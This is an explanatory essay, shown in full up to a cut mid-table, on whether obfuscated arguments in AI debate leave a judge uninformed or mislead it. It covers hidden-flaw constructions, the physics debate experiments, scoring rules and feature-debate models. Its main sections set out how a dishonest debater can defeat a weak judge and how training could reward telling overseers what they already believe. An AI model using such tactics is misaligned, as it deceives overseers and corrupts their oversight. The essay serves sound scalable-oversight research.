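# Do obfuscated AI debates mislead the judge or only leave the judge uninformed?

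## What an obfuscated debate is, and two ways it can fail the judge

AI debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that is too complex for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, picks the winner. Developers would use the verdicts as the reward in training, so that a system learns to give answers it can defend against a capable critic.

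A major obstacle to debate is the obfuscated argument: a long argument that both debaters know to be flawed, in which neither can find the flawed step. Researchers agree that such arguments can ruin a debate, but their descriptions of the ruin differ. On some accounts the judge comes away having learned nothing. On others the judge comes away believing whatever the dishonest debater argued for, which is a good deal worse. ("Dishonest" here means only that the debater defends an incorrect answer, and "honest" that the debater defends the correct one, whatever their motives.)

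### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, the system can state its opening answer without running the debate.

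Irving and colleagues use choosing a holiday as their running example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison of the two places would branch into hundreds of considerations, but the debate follows a single line of argument, and the judge has to assess only where it ends. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true as an empirical question for each setting.

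Their second example shows how a refutation is supposed to work. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half, Bob again names the false part, and after about twenty splits they disagree about one number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues showed that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, this kind of play lets a judge who can do only quick computations settle any problem in PSPACE, a class containing problems far too large for that judge to solve alone.

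Bob wins because his unlimited computing power lets him identify the false half-count at every split. If he knew only that the total was wrong, and just one half-count was false each time, he would have to guess right twenty times in a row, and he would catch Alice in about one debate in a million.

### A flaw nobody can point to

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that human debaters could put their opponents in much this position. They had been running debates on physics questions with human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. (Their simplest illustrations come from factoring a large number and from formal logic.)

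In a more familiar example, a contractor writes a 1,000-line payroll function over a weekend. Two experienced engineers read it and are certain it contains a bug, because all the similar code they have seen had one, but neither can find it. Their manager, who can follow one line at a time, has to decide whether the company should use the function. One engineer argues for using it and asks the other to name the faulty line. The other can only reply that each line has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be. The manager checks one line and finds nothing wrong. If there is a single bad line, one check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, the manager would have to check 950 lines, so the debate would save almost no work.

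Now suppose that the function is correct and the dishonest engineer is the one attacking it. He insists that there is a bug somewhere but says he can't locate it. The manager checks a line and finds nothing wrong. To the manager, the two debates look the same. The core of the problem, as Barnes and Christiano describe it, is that almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct, as is every step the judge checks in the honest one. They add that the obfuscated argument works only if the engineer defending the correct function can't convince the manager that her opponent would have found a bug by now if there were one. If she could, his failure to find one would count as evidence that the function is correct. She might be unable to convince the manager because, for instance, her confidence comes from years of reading code and she has no way to pass it on.

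A dishonest debater can obfuscate even against an equally strong opponent. Irving and colleagues had already warned that a much stronger debater may tell lies its opponent cannot refute, and they proposed having one system play both sides. This doesn't prevent obfuscation, because a copy of the dishonest debater is as confused by the argument as the original. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the problem in terms of effort. Using a modest amount of computation, the dishonest debater forces the honest one to solve an intractable problem in order to win. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) concludes that debate cannot work if honest debaters have no efficient way to counter bad-faith arguments.

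### Erasure and steering

Suppose the manager initially gives the function a 40 percent chance of being correct, then checks ten lines and finds no errors. A correct function would always pass those checks, and a function with one bad line would pass them 99 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, his 40 percent rises to 40.2 percent. If he reasons this way and gives no weight to the engineers' confidence, the debate barely changes his belief.

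He might instead approve the function because the critic, challenged to name one bad line out of a thousand, couldn't do it. The engineer defending a buggy function would then win, and she would win with almost any buggy function of that length.

The first outcome is erasure. Let *p* be the judge's prior, the probability the judge assigns to an answer before hearing the debate, and let *q* be the probability afterwards. Under erasure, *q* = *p* on each question, not just on average. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives an early description of how this can happen. A dishonest debater makes plausible claims that take a long time to rebut, until the judge "runs out of patience" and goes with a surface impression of the topic.

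The second outcome is steering, in which the verdict changes when the dishonest debater changes sides. A yes/no question gives the dishonest debater only one side to take, so the definition requires a pair of questions that look alike to the judge, where the correct answer is yes to the first and no to the second. The dishonest debater argues for no in the first debate and yes in the second. An erased judge returns the same verdict both times and is right once, while a steered judge returns no and then yes and is wrong both times. When a question has more than two possible answers, one question is enough, because the dishonest debater can move from one wrong answer to another, and a steered judge's verdict moves too. The speaking order has to be the same in the debates being compared. The same 2019 paper raises the possibility of a judge who always sides with the last speaker, and such a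 judge would appear steered whenever the dishonest debater spoke last.

The literature doesn't always distinguish steering (misleading the judge) from erasure (leaving the judge uninformed). According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a debater in the classic protocols loses by failing to identify a flaw in the opponent's argument, so obfuscated arguments are a way to "force a draw". A loss for the honest debater would be steering, while a draw is closer to erasure. The paper's two claims are consistent only if the honest debater has also made an argument that nobody can fault, so that neither debater identifies a flaw.

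Complexity theorists use the terms completeness and soundness for what a protocol should guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines both for a game in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, Alice can always win by arguing honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, whatever Alice does.

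Erasure is a failure of completeness and steering is a failure of soundness, but the match depends on the default verdict, which is what the procedure concludes when neither side has made its case. Suppose that the default is to treat Alice's claim as unproven. An erased judge who began undecided then accepts nothing, and Alice's true claims fail along with her false ones. The protocol loses true answers but lets no false ones through. A steered judge accepts her false claims, so soundness is gone, and if Bob is the dishonest one the same judge also throws out her true claims. The match is less clean when the judge must pick one of two answers. An erased judge then falls back on the prior, and false answers win wherever the prior favoured them. Those are errors that the debate failed to correct, and the judge would have made them without it. (Some protocols let the judge return "undecided"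 instead.)

### Counting the errors

That last distinction gives a practical test. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, and the judge's prior favours the true answer on 60 of them. A judge who sees the questions and answers but no debate scores 60, which is the blind baseline. Under pure erasure, the judge still scores 60 after the debates, and all 40 errors are on questions where the prior was already wrong. Steering can be detected on the other 60 questions, where it turns right beliefs into wrong ones. On the 40 questions where the prior was wrong, a win for the dishonest debater is consistent with either failure, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

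The score is 60 + *c* − *d*, where *c* is the number of wrong beliefs the debates correct and *d* is the number of right beliefs they overturn. Quite different debates can therefore produce similar scores.

| Effect of the debates on the judge | Right beliefs kept (of 60) | Wrong beliefs corrected (of 40) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure erasure) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Steering in every debate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
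| Steering in a quarter of debates, otherwise none | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Such confusion that the judge tosses a coin | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Honest debaters correct 15, dishonest ones overturn 15 | 45 | 15 | 60 |

An experimenter who reports only the score cannot tell the first row from the last, even though dishonest debaters talked the judge out of the truth fifteen times in the last row. A score below 60 rules out pure erasure, unless the low score is due to chance, but it doesn't establish steering. A muddled judge also loses points, as the row with the coin shows. The two rates of change help distinguish a muddled judge from a steered one. The coin-tosser abandons half of the right beliefs and half of the wrong ones, whereas a steered judge abandons right beliefs at a much higher rate than wrong ones.

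Real experiments have produced averages that mislead in this way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate or a consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer with no opponent. Consultancy lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, but among judges who started from mainstream views, 22.9 percent of judgments went from right to wrong. The two figures cover different groups of judges, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the 1.4-point fall doesn't show how often the adviser changed a correct judgment to a wrong one. Debate raised average accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, though 8.6 percent of the mainstream judges' judgments still went from right to wrong.

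Whether a count like this is possible depends on how the experimenter measures the baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with a separate condition in which the judge sees only the answers. This shows how much a debate adds overall, but not which judges changed their views or in which direction. The experimenter can learn that only by recording each judge's view of each question both before and after the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this, and arranged for about half of the judges to start from a false general belief about the topic. In a separate run without that arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, scored 85.3 percent before the debates and 78.9 percent after them. Pure erasure does not easily explain this fall, although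 at *p* = .068 the fall could still be chance. The result is relevant to how to count errors but hardly at all to obfuscation, because each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, too little room for an obfuscated argument of any size.

### Who picks the false answer

In most debate experiments, the experimenter tells one debater to defend the correct answer and the other to defend a particular wrong one. Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which both agents choose what to argue for, and neither has to lie. The researchers fixed the roles in their own experiments because, if an honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy and an agent trained to play optimally would adopt it.

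The reverse inference is weaker. Suppose a question has one correct answer and two wrong ones, and the dishonest debater wins 70 percent of the time with the plausible wrong answer and 10 percent with the silly one. If the experimenter assigns them equally often, the reported win rate is 40 percent. A debater free to choose would take the plausible answer and win 70 percent of the time, but would still usually lose with the silly one. The 40 percent figure therefore measures neither how often the best available lie wins nor whether a debater can make the judge accept any answer it picks. Two-answer experiments have a related problem. Under pure erasure, with the prior from the 100-question test, a dishonest debater assigned its answer wins 40 debates out of 100 without influencing the judge. If the debaters could choose, both would defend whatever the judge already believed.

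The 2018 experiment came closer than most to testing free choice. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, with an image classifier as the judge. The debaters saw the whole digit and the judge saw six pixels of it. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time, which isn't a blind baseline because random pixels carry some information. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of images. The liar was credited with the other 11.1 percent because at least one of the nine wrong digits could win on each. The successful lies clustered on a few digits, since it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Even on those images, the liar probably had only one or two workable lies, not a free choice of wrong digits. The players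 could not misreport a pixel and the game ended after six moves, so it could not test a long argument with a hidden flaw.

### What a judge can do afterwards

Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." A judge whom the debate leaves uninformed still has an accurate sense of how little it settled. Suppose a judge gives the true answer 60 percent both before and after the debate. An independent test then returns a result that is nine times as likely if that answer is true as if it is false. The judge's confidence rises to 93 percent, just as it would have without the debate. If the dishonest debater had instead lowered the judge's confidence to 5 percent, the same result would raise it only to 32 percent, and the judge would still favour the false answer. The misled judge would also be less likely to ask for the test, because the question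 would seem settled.

An uninformed judge does more harm when the verdicts serve as a training reward. A judge who learns nothing from the debates but must still name a winner rewards the answers that fit the prior. The system therefore learns to tell its judges what they already think, including on the 40 questions where they are mistaken. Developers could at least discover this by comparing the verdicts with a blind baseline. If the judge is steered, training rewards the system for building arguments that nobody can check, and the system can earn that reward even when it defends a false answer, on any of the 100 questions.

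## Arguments with one flaw nobody can find

The bug in the payroll example was accidental, but a dishonest debater has to hide a flaw on purpose, in an argument for whatever answer it must defend. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano gave two simple ways to construct such an argument, one from cryptography and one from formal logic, along with a looser recipe for questions in ordinary language. The same argument can leave one judge uninformed and mislead another, depending on what each concludes after searching for the flaw and not finding it.

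### Factoring a large number

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two very large primes, which are extremely hard to recover from it. Suppose the debaters must say whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater correctly says it does and runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The honest debater also gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. Together these claims imply that it has no prime factors at all.

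The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims look equally doubtful. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell which side of X to search could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere.

In a version from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Alice cuts the whole range into many intervals and claims that none contains a prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, since there are only two prime factors. Bob can't tell which, so he has to search every interval, and the debate saves no work.

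Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would be a problem in a real debate, because the two arguments are so different. The proof behind the primality test is short, and a mistake in it would be far easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. If a competent critic would find any mistake in the proof 90 percent of the time, then finding none is ten times as likely when the proof is sound as when it is flawed, which is good evidence for the honest side. A critic would almost never find the factor hidden in Alice's intervals, so failing to find it is almost no evidence. Barnes made the same point in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. The honest debater only has to make the judge understand this difference.

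That escape requires the judge to compare whole arguments. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a 2019 case in *Writeup* in which Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was confident that they do, ignoring friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued from Bernoulli's principle that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go further. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the error. A judge might well have preferred the perpetual-motion argument, which is short. But the researchers wanted the verdict to depend on one very small claim, because they doubted that judges could weigh two large arguments in a field they don't understand.

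*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a different reply to the factoring trick. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob already knows the answer, so he can catch her if she pretends to know and gets it wrong. A commenter pointed out that she could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if the two problems were known to be equally hard, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalise that.

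### One false leaf among 1,024

The formal-logic construction shows how to hide a flaw as deeply as one likes. The dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks a proposition A that both debaters consider as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

(1) A

(2) A implies F

Suppose an argument for a false claim F rests on two statements, (1) that A is true and (2) that A implies F. Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, (2) is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, (1) is false, while (2) is true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which statement to attack.

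The debater now defends each half in the same spirit, using two more fifty-fifty propositions, B and C:

(1.1) B implies A

(1.2) (B implies A) implies A

(2.1) C implies (A implies F)

(2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

These four claims are the leaves of the argument, the final sub-claims that the judge is supposed to check directly. Only one of them is false:

| A | Next proposition | The false leaf |
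|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |

If the three propositions are independent, each leaf has a 25 percent chance of being the false one.

The second round of splitting works on any claim. To defend a claim X, the debater picks a new proposition P that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts "P implies X" and "(P implies X) implies X". If X is true, both parts are true. If X is false, exactly one part is false, which is "P implies X" when P is true and "(P implies X) implies X" when P is false. When X is false, each further round doubles the number of leaves, and exactly one of them is still false. After *d* rounds there are 2^*d* leaves, and any given leaf has a 1 in 2^*d* chance of being the false one. With ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, so an honest debater who has to guess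 which half to attack at every split will reach the false leaf about once in a thousand debates.

The opening split, into A and "A implies F", has a small defect, because A might be false even if F were true. An argument for a true claim could then contain a false leaf. The calculations below assume the general split is used from the start, so that a true claim has no false leaves and a false claim has one.

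The construction also has a weakness, because a judge could find the false leaf by settling only ten propositions, starting with A, then B or C, and so on down the tree. Learning whether A is true would rule out half the leaves, and nine more answers would locate the flaw. The trick therefore works only when a judge can check the leaves but can't settle the propositions that the debater used to split them. Factoring has this property, since anyone can search a narrow interval for a factor, but there is no known shortcut for deciding which half of the range to search.

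Li and colleagues studied protocols that can ask for a human judgment on any claim but can't use anything about how people reach their judgments. They proved that the number of queries needed to find a flawed sub-claim grows as *ρ*^*d*, where *ρ* measures how sensitive each step is to errors in its parts and *d* is the number of rounds. A step that needs both of its two parts to be true has a *ρ* of 2, so ten rounds require on the order of a thousand queries. Changing the order of the questions can't avoid this growth. Li and colleagues conclude that progress requires using what is known about human judgments.

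### The answer is an input to the recipe

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for ordinary questions. The debater starts with an answer it needs to defend, which "may or may not be true". It looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help to support the answer. It must also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process to defend those arguments. After enough rounds, either the debater is defending something true, or it has collected so many false assumptions that the original answer follows easily.

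The recipe is the same whichever answer the debater starts with. One question in the physics debates asked what happens to the water level in a tub when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays almost exactly the same, but a dishonest debater could follow the same steps to argue that it falls or that it rises. Steering the judge requires this freedom to choose the false answer, and a judge who gives the finished argument some weight.

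Barnes has since said it is plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. According to a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves, which may often be hard outside special cases like factoring.

A counting example from Barnes and colleagues gives one such limit. Suppose the debaters have to say how many numbers in a large range meet some condition. They know the total and can count exactly within any of 1,024 small blocks, but they can only estimate the counts for ranges between those sizes. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. At each split, it estimates the count for each half and adds half of the remaining excess to each. By the time the debate reaches single blocks, about eight contain an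 error and the rest are correct. An honest debater choosing at random would find an error about once in 128 debates.

If the dishonest debater had claimed a total 512 too high, about half the blocks would be wrong and the honest debater would catch the lie half the time. Putting the whole excess into one block wouldn't help, because the count for that block's part of the range would be far from the estimate. The dishonest debater can therefore choose only among false totals close to the truth. In the logic example, by contrast, a wildly false claim and a nearly true one each require only one false leaf.

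### What ten clean checks are worth

A judge who checks ten of 1,024 leaves at random and finds them all true learns almost nothing, like the manager in the payroll example who found ten clean lines. All ten are certain to be true if the answer is right, and they will be true 99.0 percent of the time if it is wrong. This is erasure even though the judge has made no mistake, because the evidence ratio is 1,024/1,014, or about 1.01, which raises a prior of 50 percent only to 50.2 percent.

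With *n* leaves and *k* clean checks, the ratio is *n*/(*n* − *k*). Ten checks are quite informative about a small argument, but they quickly become less informative with each extra round of splitting.

| Rounds of splitting | Leaves | Evidence ratio after ten clean checks | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2.67 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.45 | 59.3% |
| 7 | 128 | 1.08 | 52.0% |
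| 10 | 1,024 | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1.001 | 50.03% |

The judge would have to check 911 of the 1,024 leaves to go from 50 to 90 percent confidence in the argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer able to do that much checking could skip the debate, have both sides write out their arguments in full, and run a checker over every step.

The checks are even less informative when both debaters present arguments of the same size. Suppose the judge checks ten leaves on each side and finds no errors. If the first answer is right, the ten checks on its side were certain to pass and the ten on the other side had a 99 percent chance of passing. If the second answer is right, these probabilities are swapped. The result is equally likely either way, so the evidence ratio is exactly 1 and the judge stays at the prior.

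Random checks are much more informative when a false conclusion requires many false leaves. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it. Each random check has a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her, so ten clean checks raise a 50 percent prior to about 95 percent. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper among the 50 is enough to make the claim false, and ten clean checks raise the prior only to 56 percent.

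Barnes and Christiano similarly would trust a debate over a large argument only if a random search could find the argument's flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it stays correct unless it contains many errors. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### Treating silence as proof

The judge in these calculations doesn't credit an argument just because nobody has refuted it, but the 2019 debate rules did. Barnes and colleagues write that if one debater makes an argument and the other can't exhibit a flaw in it, "we assume that the argument is correct". Under that rule, a dishonest debater whose argument has one flaw among 1,024 leaves wins 99 percent of the time, because ten random checks usually miss the flaw. The judge then accepts whichever answer the dishonest debater chose. If the debater starts from "rise" instead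 of "down", the judge concludes that the water rises. The same ten checks moved the judge in these calculations only from 50 to 50.2 percent.

The same document also says that a dishonest debater can use a long, confusing argument to "force a draw". As in the later safety case sketch, this happens only if the honest debater has also made an argument that nobody can fault. Both arguments then count as correct under the rule, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them.

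Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater made a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it. They therefore made the rules symmetrical, so that both sides argue for an answer and both raise objections. This gives the honest debater some protection against steering, but only when the correct answer has an argument that also survives objections.

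The opposite default verdict, under which a long argument counts as unproven, would shut out false answers at the price of some true ones. Barnes appears to have had this trade-off in mind in 2025, when she remarked that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. She doesn't regard it as the milder failure, though. She told Filan that she was just as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that always ended in a draw would be unusable. (Allowing the judge to withhold a verdict makes the draw explicit but doesn't answer the question.)

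### The physics debates

The evidence that people can build these arguments comes from a project at OpenAI that began in 2019. Barnes and colleagues took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require little mathematics. To imitate the gap between a very capable AI system and its human supervisor, they used debaters who knew the physics well and judges who did not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

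They began with free-text debates. The debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. These debates went badly, partly because the workers rushed. But the debates didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand, and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case.

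The team responded with a more rigid format. In each round, both debaters made an argument of two to four claims within 250 characters, then objected to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the final round. The team also let debaters question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, which made it harder to change the meaning of a word halfway through. (With human debaters they had to approximate this, for example by going back and replaying part of the debate.)

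A later rule deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next. This favours a debater who knows where the flaw is, because finding it will gain more points than the choices lose. Obfuscation defeats the rule because the honest debater has to guess at each split, loses points each time, and usually arrives at a claim that is true.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three, about icebergs, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string, as trees of questions and sub-questions. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every node, because it was unclear at the early branches which half contained the mistake.

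They also published two unfinished honest arguments for comparison. Each already had more than 20 nodes, so the judge can't simply penalise length. In one of them, with less than half the tree written out, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. But small doubts add up when every step has to hold. If 30 independent steps each have a 96 percent chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 29 percent chance. At 99 percent each, it has a 74 percent chance. To favour the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably an unreasonable demand. In the iceberg argument, they thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular node, and would have to restructure that part of the case.

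Barnes and Christiano reported no win rates for obfuscated arguments and no figures for judges' beliefs before and after hearing one, so we don't know how often the arguments worked. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". She was pessimistic herself, but she didn't think the team had established the result in a way that should persuade other people.

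The trees are therefore evidence that knowledgeable people can write arguments whose flaws seem hard to locate to the people who wrote them. Another expert might have found the flaws quickly. But if human debaters had failed to write such arguments, that wouldn't have been very reassuring, because, as the same reply noted, people may not be naturally good at a strategy that AI systems could learn. In free-text debates, it was less clear that obfuscation gave the dishonest debater an extra advantage, since so many other evasions were available. The physics debates provide no measurements of whether obfuscation misled judges or only left them uninformed.

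### Rewards at the leaves

Even when a debate reaches a claim that the judge can check, the scoring rule can reward dishonesty. Suppose the claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge picks as winner whoever gave the higher probability to the correct outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to overstate their confidence.

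Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score for stating the probability it actually believes. Under a logarithmic score, each debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be the case. The honest debater loses about 0.02 points on each true leaf but gains about 5.3 on each false one. Its average advantage is

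0.98 × ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 0.086.

That is an advantage of roughly 0.09 nats (the unit for scores that use natural logarithms), but all of it comes from the two leaves in a hundred that are false.

An obfuscated argument makes the honest debater's advantage much smaller. With one false leaf in 1,024, the honest debater should give each leaf a 99.90 percent chance of being true. Its average advantage over an opponent who says 99.999 percent is only 0.0035 nats. In about a thousand debates, it would lose a tiny amount in nearly every one and gain a large amount in one. The incentive to be honest still exists in theory, but a training process would need very many debates and an extremely accurate judge to detect it.

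Human judges are unlikely to be that accurate. In the earlier example, where the leaf has a 98 percent chance of being true, a judge might get 5 percent of such leaves wrong. Each mistaken verdict shifts the score by about 5.3 nats, so if all the errors went the same way, they could move the average by 0.27 nats, three times the honest debater's advantage. The errors can help or hurt the honest debater, depending on which mistakes the judge makes and whether the dishonest debater overstates or understates the chance that the leaf is true. The table gives the honest debater's average advantage, in nats, against each kind of opponent.

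| The judge's errors | Opponent says 99.99% | Opponent says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.086 | +0.051 |
| Rejects true leaves, 5% of the total | +0.352 | −0.033 |
| Gets 5% of leaves wrong at random | +0.342 | −0.030 |
| Accepts every leaf (2% errors) | −0.020 | +0.085 |

A judge who wrongly rejects claims rewards debaters who cast doubt, while accepting everything rewards those who exaggerate. The credulous judge does harm with fewer mistakes. A judge who misses about four in five of the false leaves errs on only 1.6 percent of all leaves, but that is enough to put the exaggerator ahead. The logarithmic score probably also explains why judges in the physics debates needed such high confidence. If the honest debater says 99.9 percent and the opponent says 96 percent, the score favours the honest debater only when the judge gives the claim a probability above 98.9 percent.

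A consistent bias in the judge doesn't mean the dishonest debater is steering the verdict. A judge who is too sceptical favours whoever is attacking the argument, so the same bias works against the dishonest debater when it has to defend one. The verdict depends on the judge's habits, much as an erased judge's verdict depends on the prior. But the dishonest debater may be able to steer the verdict if it can choose which leaf the judge sees, which the 2019 rules allowed as a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Suppose the judge would err in the dishonest debater's favour on a random 5 percent of leaves. An argument with 30 leaves would then have a 79 percent chance of containing at least one such leaf. A debater who knew the judge well enough to recognise that leaf could take the debate there and win, even if the honest debater knew exactly where the real flaw was.

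## Which questions mislead a judge who reasons correctly

The physics debates went wrong partly because debaters couldn't find flaws and partly because judges couldn't assess the leaves accurately enough. The model in Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* has neither problem. Its debaters know every relevant fact and never lie, and its judge calculates correctly from the facts they show. False answers still win on some questions because the judge has time for only a few facts. Usually the judge ends up with the verdict the prior already favoured, but a debater who picks true facts selectively can also turn a right belief into a wrong one.

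### Feature debates

In a feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debaters answer a question about the value of some function of those features, and the function also takes values between 0 and 1. For a yes/no question, it equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge has a prior over possible worlds. Both debaters see the whole world, and each states an answer without knowing the other's. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed *N*. The speaking order is random.

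The judge updates on these facts by Bayes' rule to get an expected value for the function. The debater whose answer is closer to that value wins. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. A debate promotes truth if, when both debaters play as well as they can, the error is zero in every world the prior allows. Kovařík and Carey also define looser versions, in which the error may be as large as some *ε* or only the average error over worlds counts.

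Under these rules, a debater does best by predicting the judge's final belief, which depends on the truth only through the facts that the debaters can show. If the speaking order doesn't change the final belief, there is one best answer. If it does, the two orders lead to different final beliefs, and every answer between them is equally good.

The judge reasons correctly only in a limited sense. It treats each fact as if it had turned up by chance and ignores why the debater chose it.

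### Ten facts to prove a yes

Suppose a chemical plant has ten valves, each equally likely to be open or closed. The question is whether all ten are open, and in fact they are. Each debater may reveal five facts, and can choose from thousands of irrelevant facts about the plant.

The honest debater reveals five open valves. The dishonest debater argues that at least one valve is closed, but it has no closed valve to show, so it spends its turns describing the colour of the walls. Five valves remain unseen, and the chance that they are all open is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, so the judge answers "no". The honest debater would need nine turns to bring the judge to 50 percent and ten to win. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one closed valve proves a "no", while proving a "yes" requires showing that all ten are open.

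The debate moved the judge towards the truth, from a prior of 1 in 1,024, but the judge would have given the same verdict without it, so in practice this is erasure. A judge who hears nothing and always says "no" is wrong about one plant in 1,024, and the debates leave that error rate unchanged. Steering is impossible here because, when every valve is open, no true fact can lower the judge's belief that they all are. If a valve is closed, the honest debater shows it and wins in a single turn.

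The result also depends heavily on the prior. If each valve had a 90 percent chance of being open, the judge would start at 35 percent, and four open valves would raise that to 53 percent, enough to win the debate.

### One unseen valve

Now suppose the question is whether the number of open valves is odd, and each valve is again equally likely to be open or closed. If the honest debater revealed nine of the ten valves, the judge would still be at exactly 50 percent, because the last valve is equally likely to make the total odd or even. A debater can settle a parity question only by revealing every relevant feature. If each debater has nine turns, the dishonest debater keeps the judge at 50 percent by never mentioning the tenth valve.

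This is erasure in the strict sense, because the belief after the debate equals the prior. If debaters may give probabilities as answers, both will say one half, which is 0.5 away from the truth in every world. The average debate error is therefore 0.5, compared with less than 0.001 for the all-open question. But the judge is no worse off than before the debate, and an answer of one half correctly reflects that the debate settled nothing. Debate error depends only on the distance from the truth, not on the judge's prior, so it can't distinguish an uninformed judge from a misled one.

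If the judge could order one debater to reveal valves 1 to 5 and the other to reveal valves 6 to 10, five turns each would settle the question. The judge has no such power in the model, and it would not help if there were more than 2*N* relevant features.

### Verdicts that flip with every fact

Parity questions work very differently when the judge has a strong expectation about each feature. Suppose the judge thinks each of ten valves has a 1 percent chance of being open, but all ten are open. Ten is even, so the correct answer to "Is the number of open valves odd?" is no. Each time the judge unexpectedly learns that a valve is open, the verdict reverses.

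| Open valves revealed | Judge's probability that the number is odd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 91.7% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
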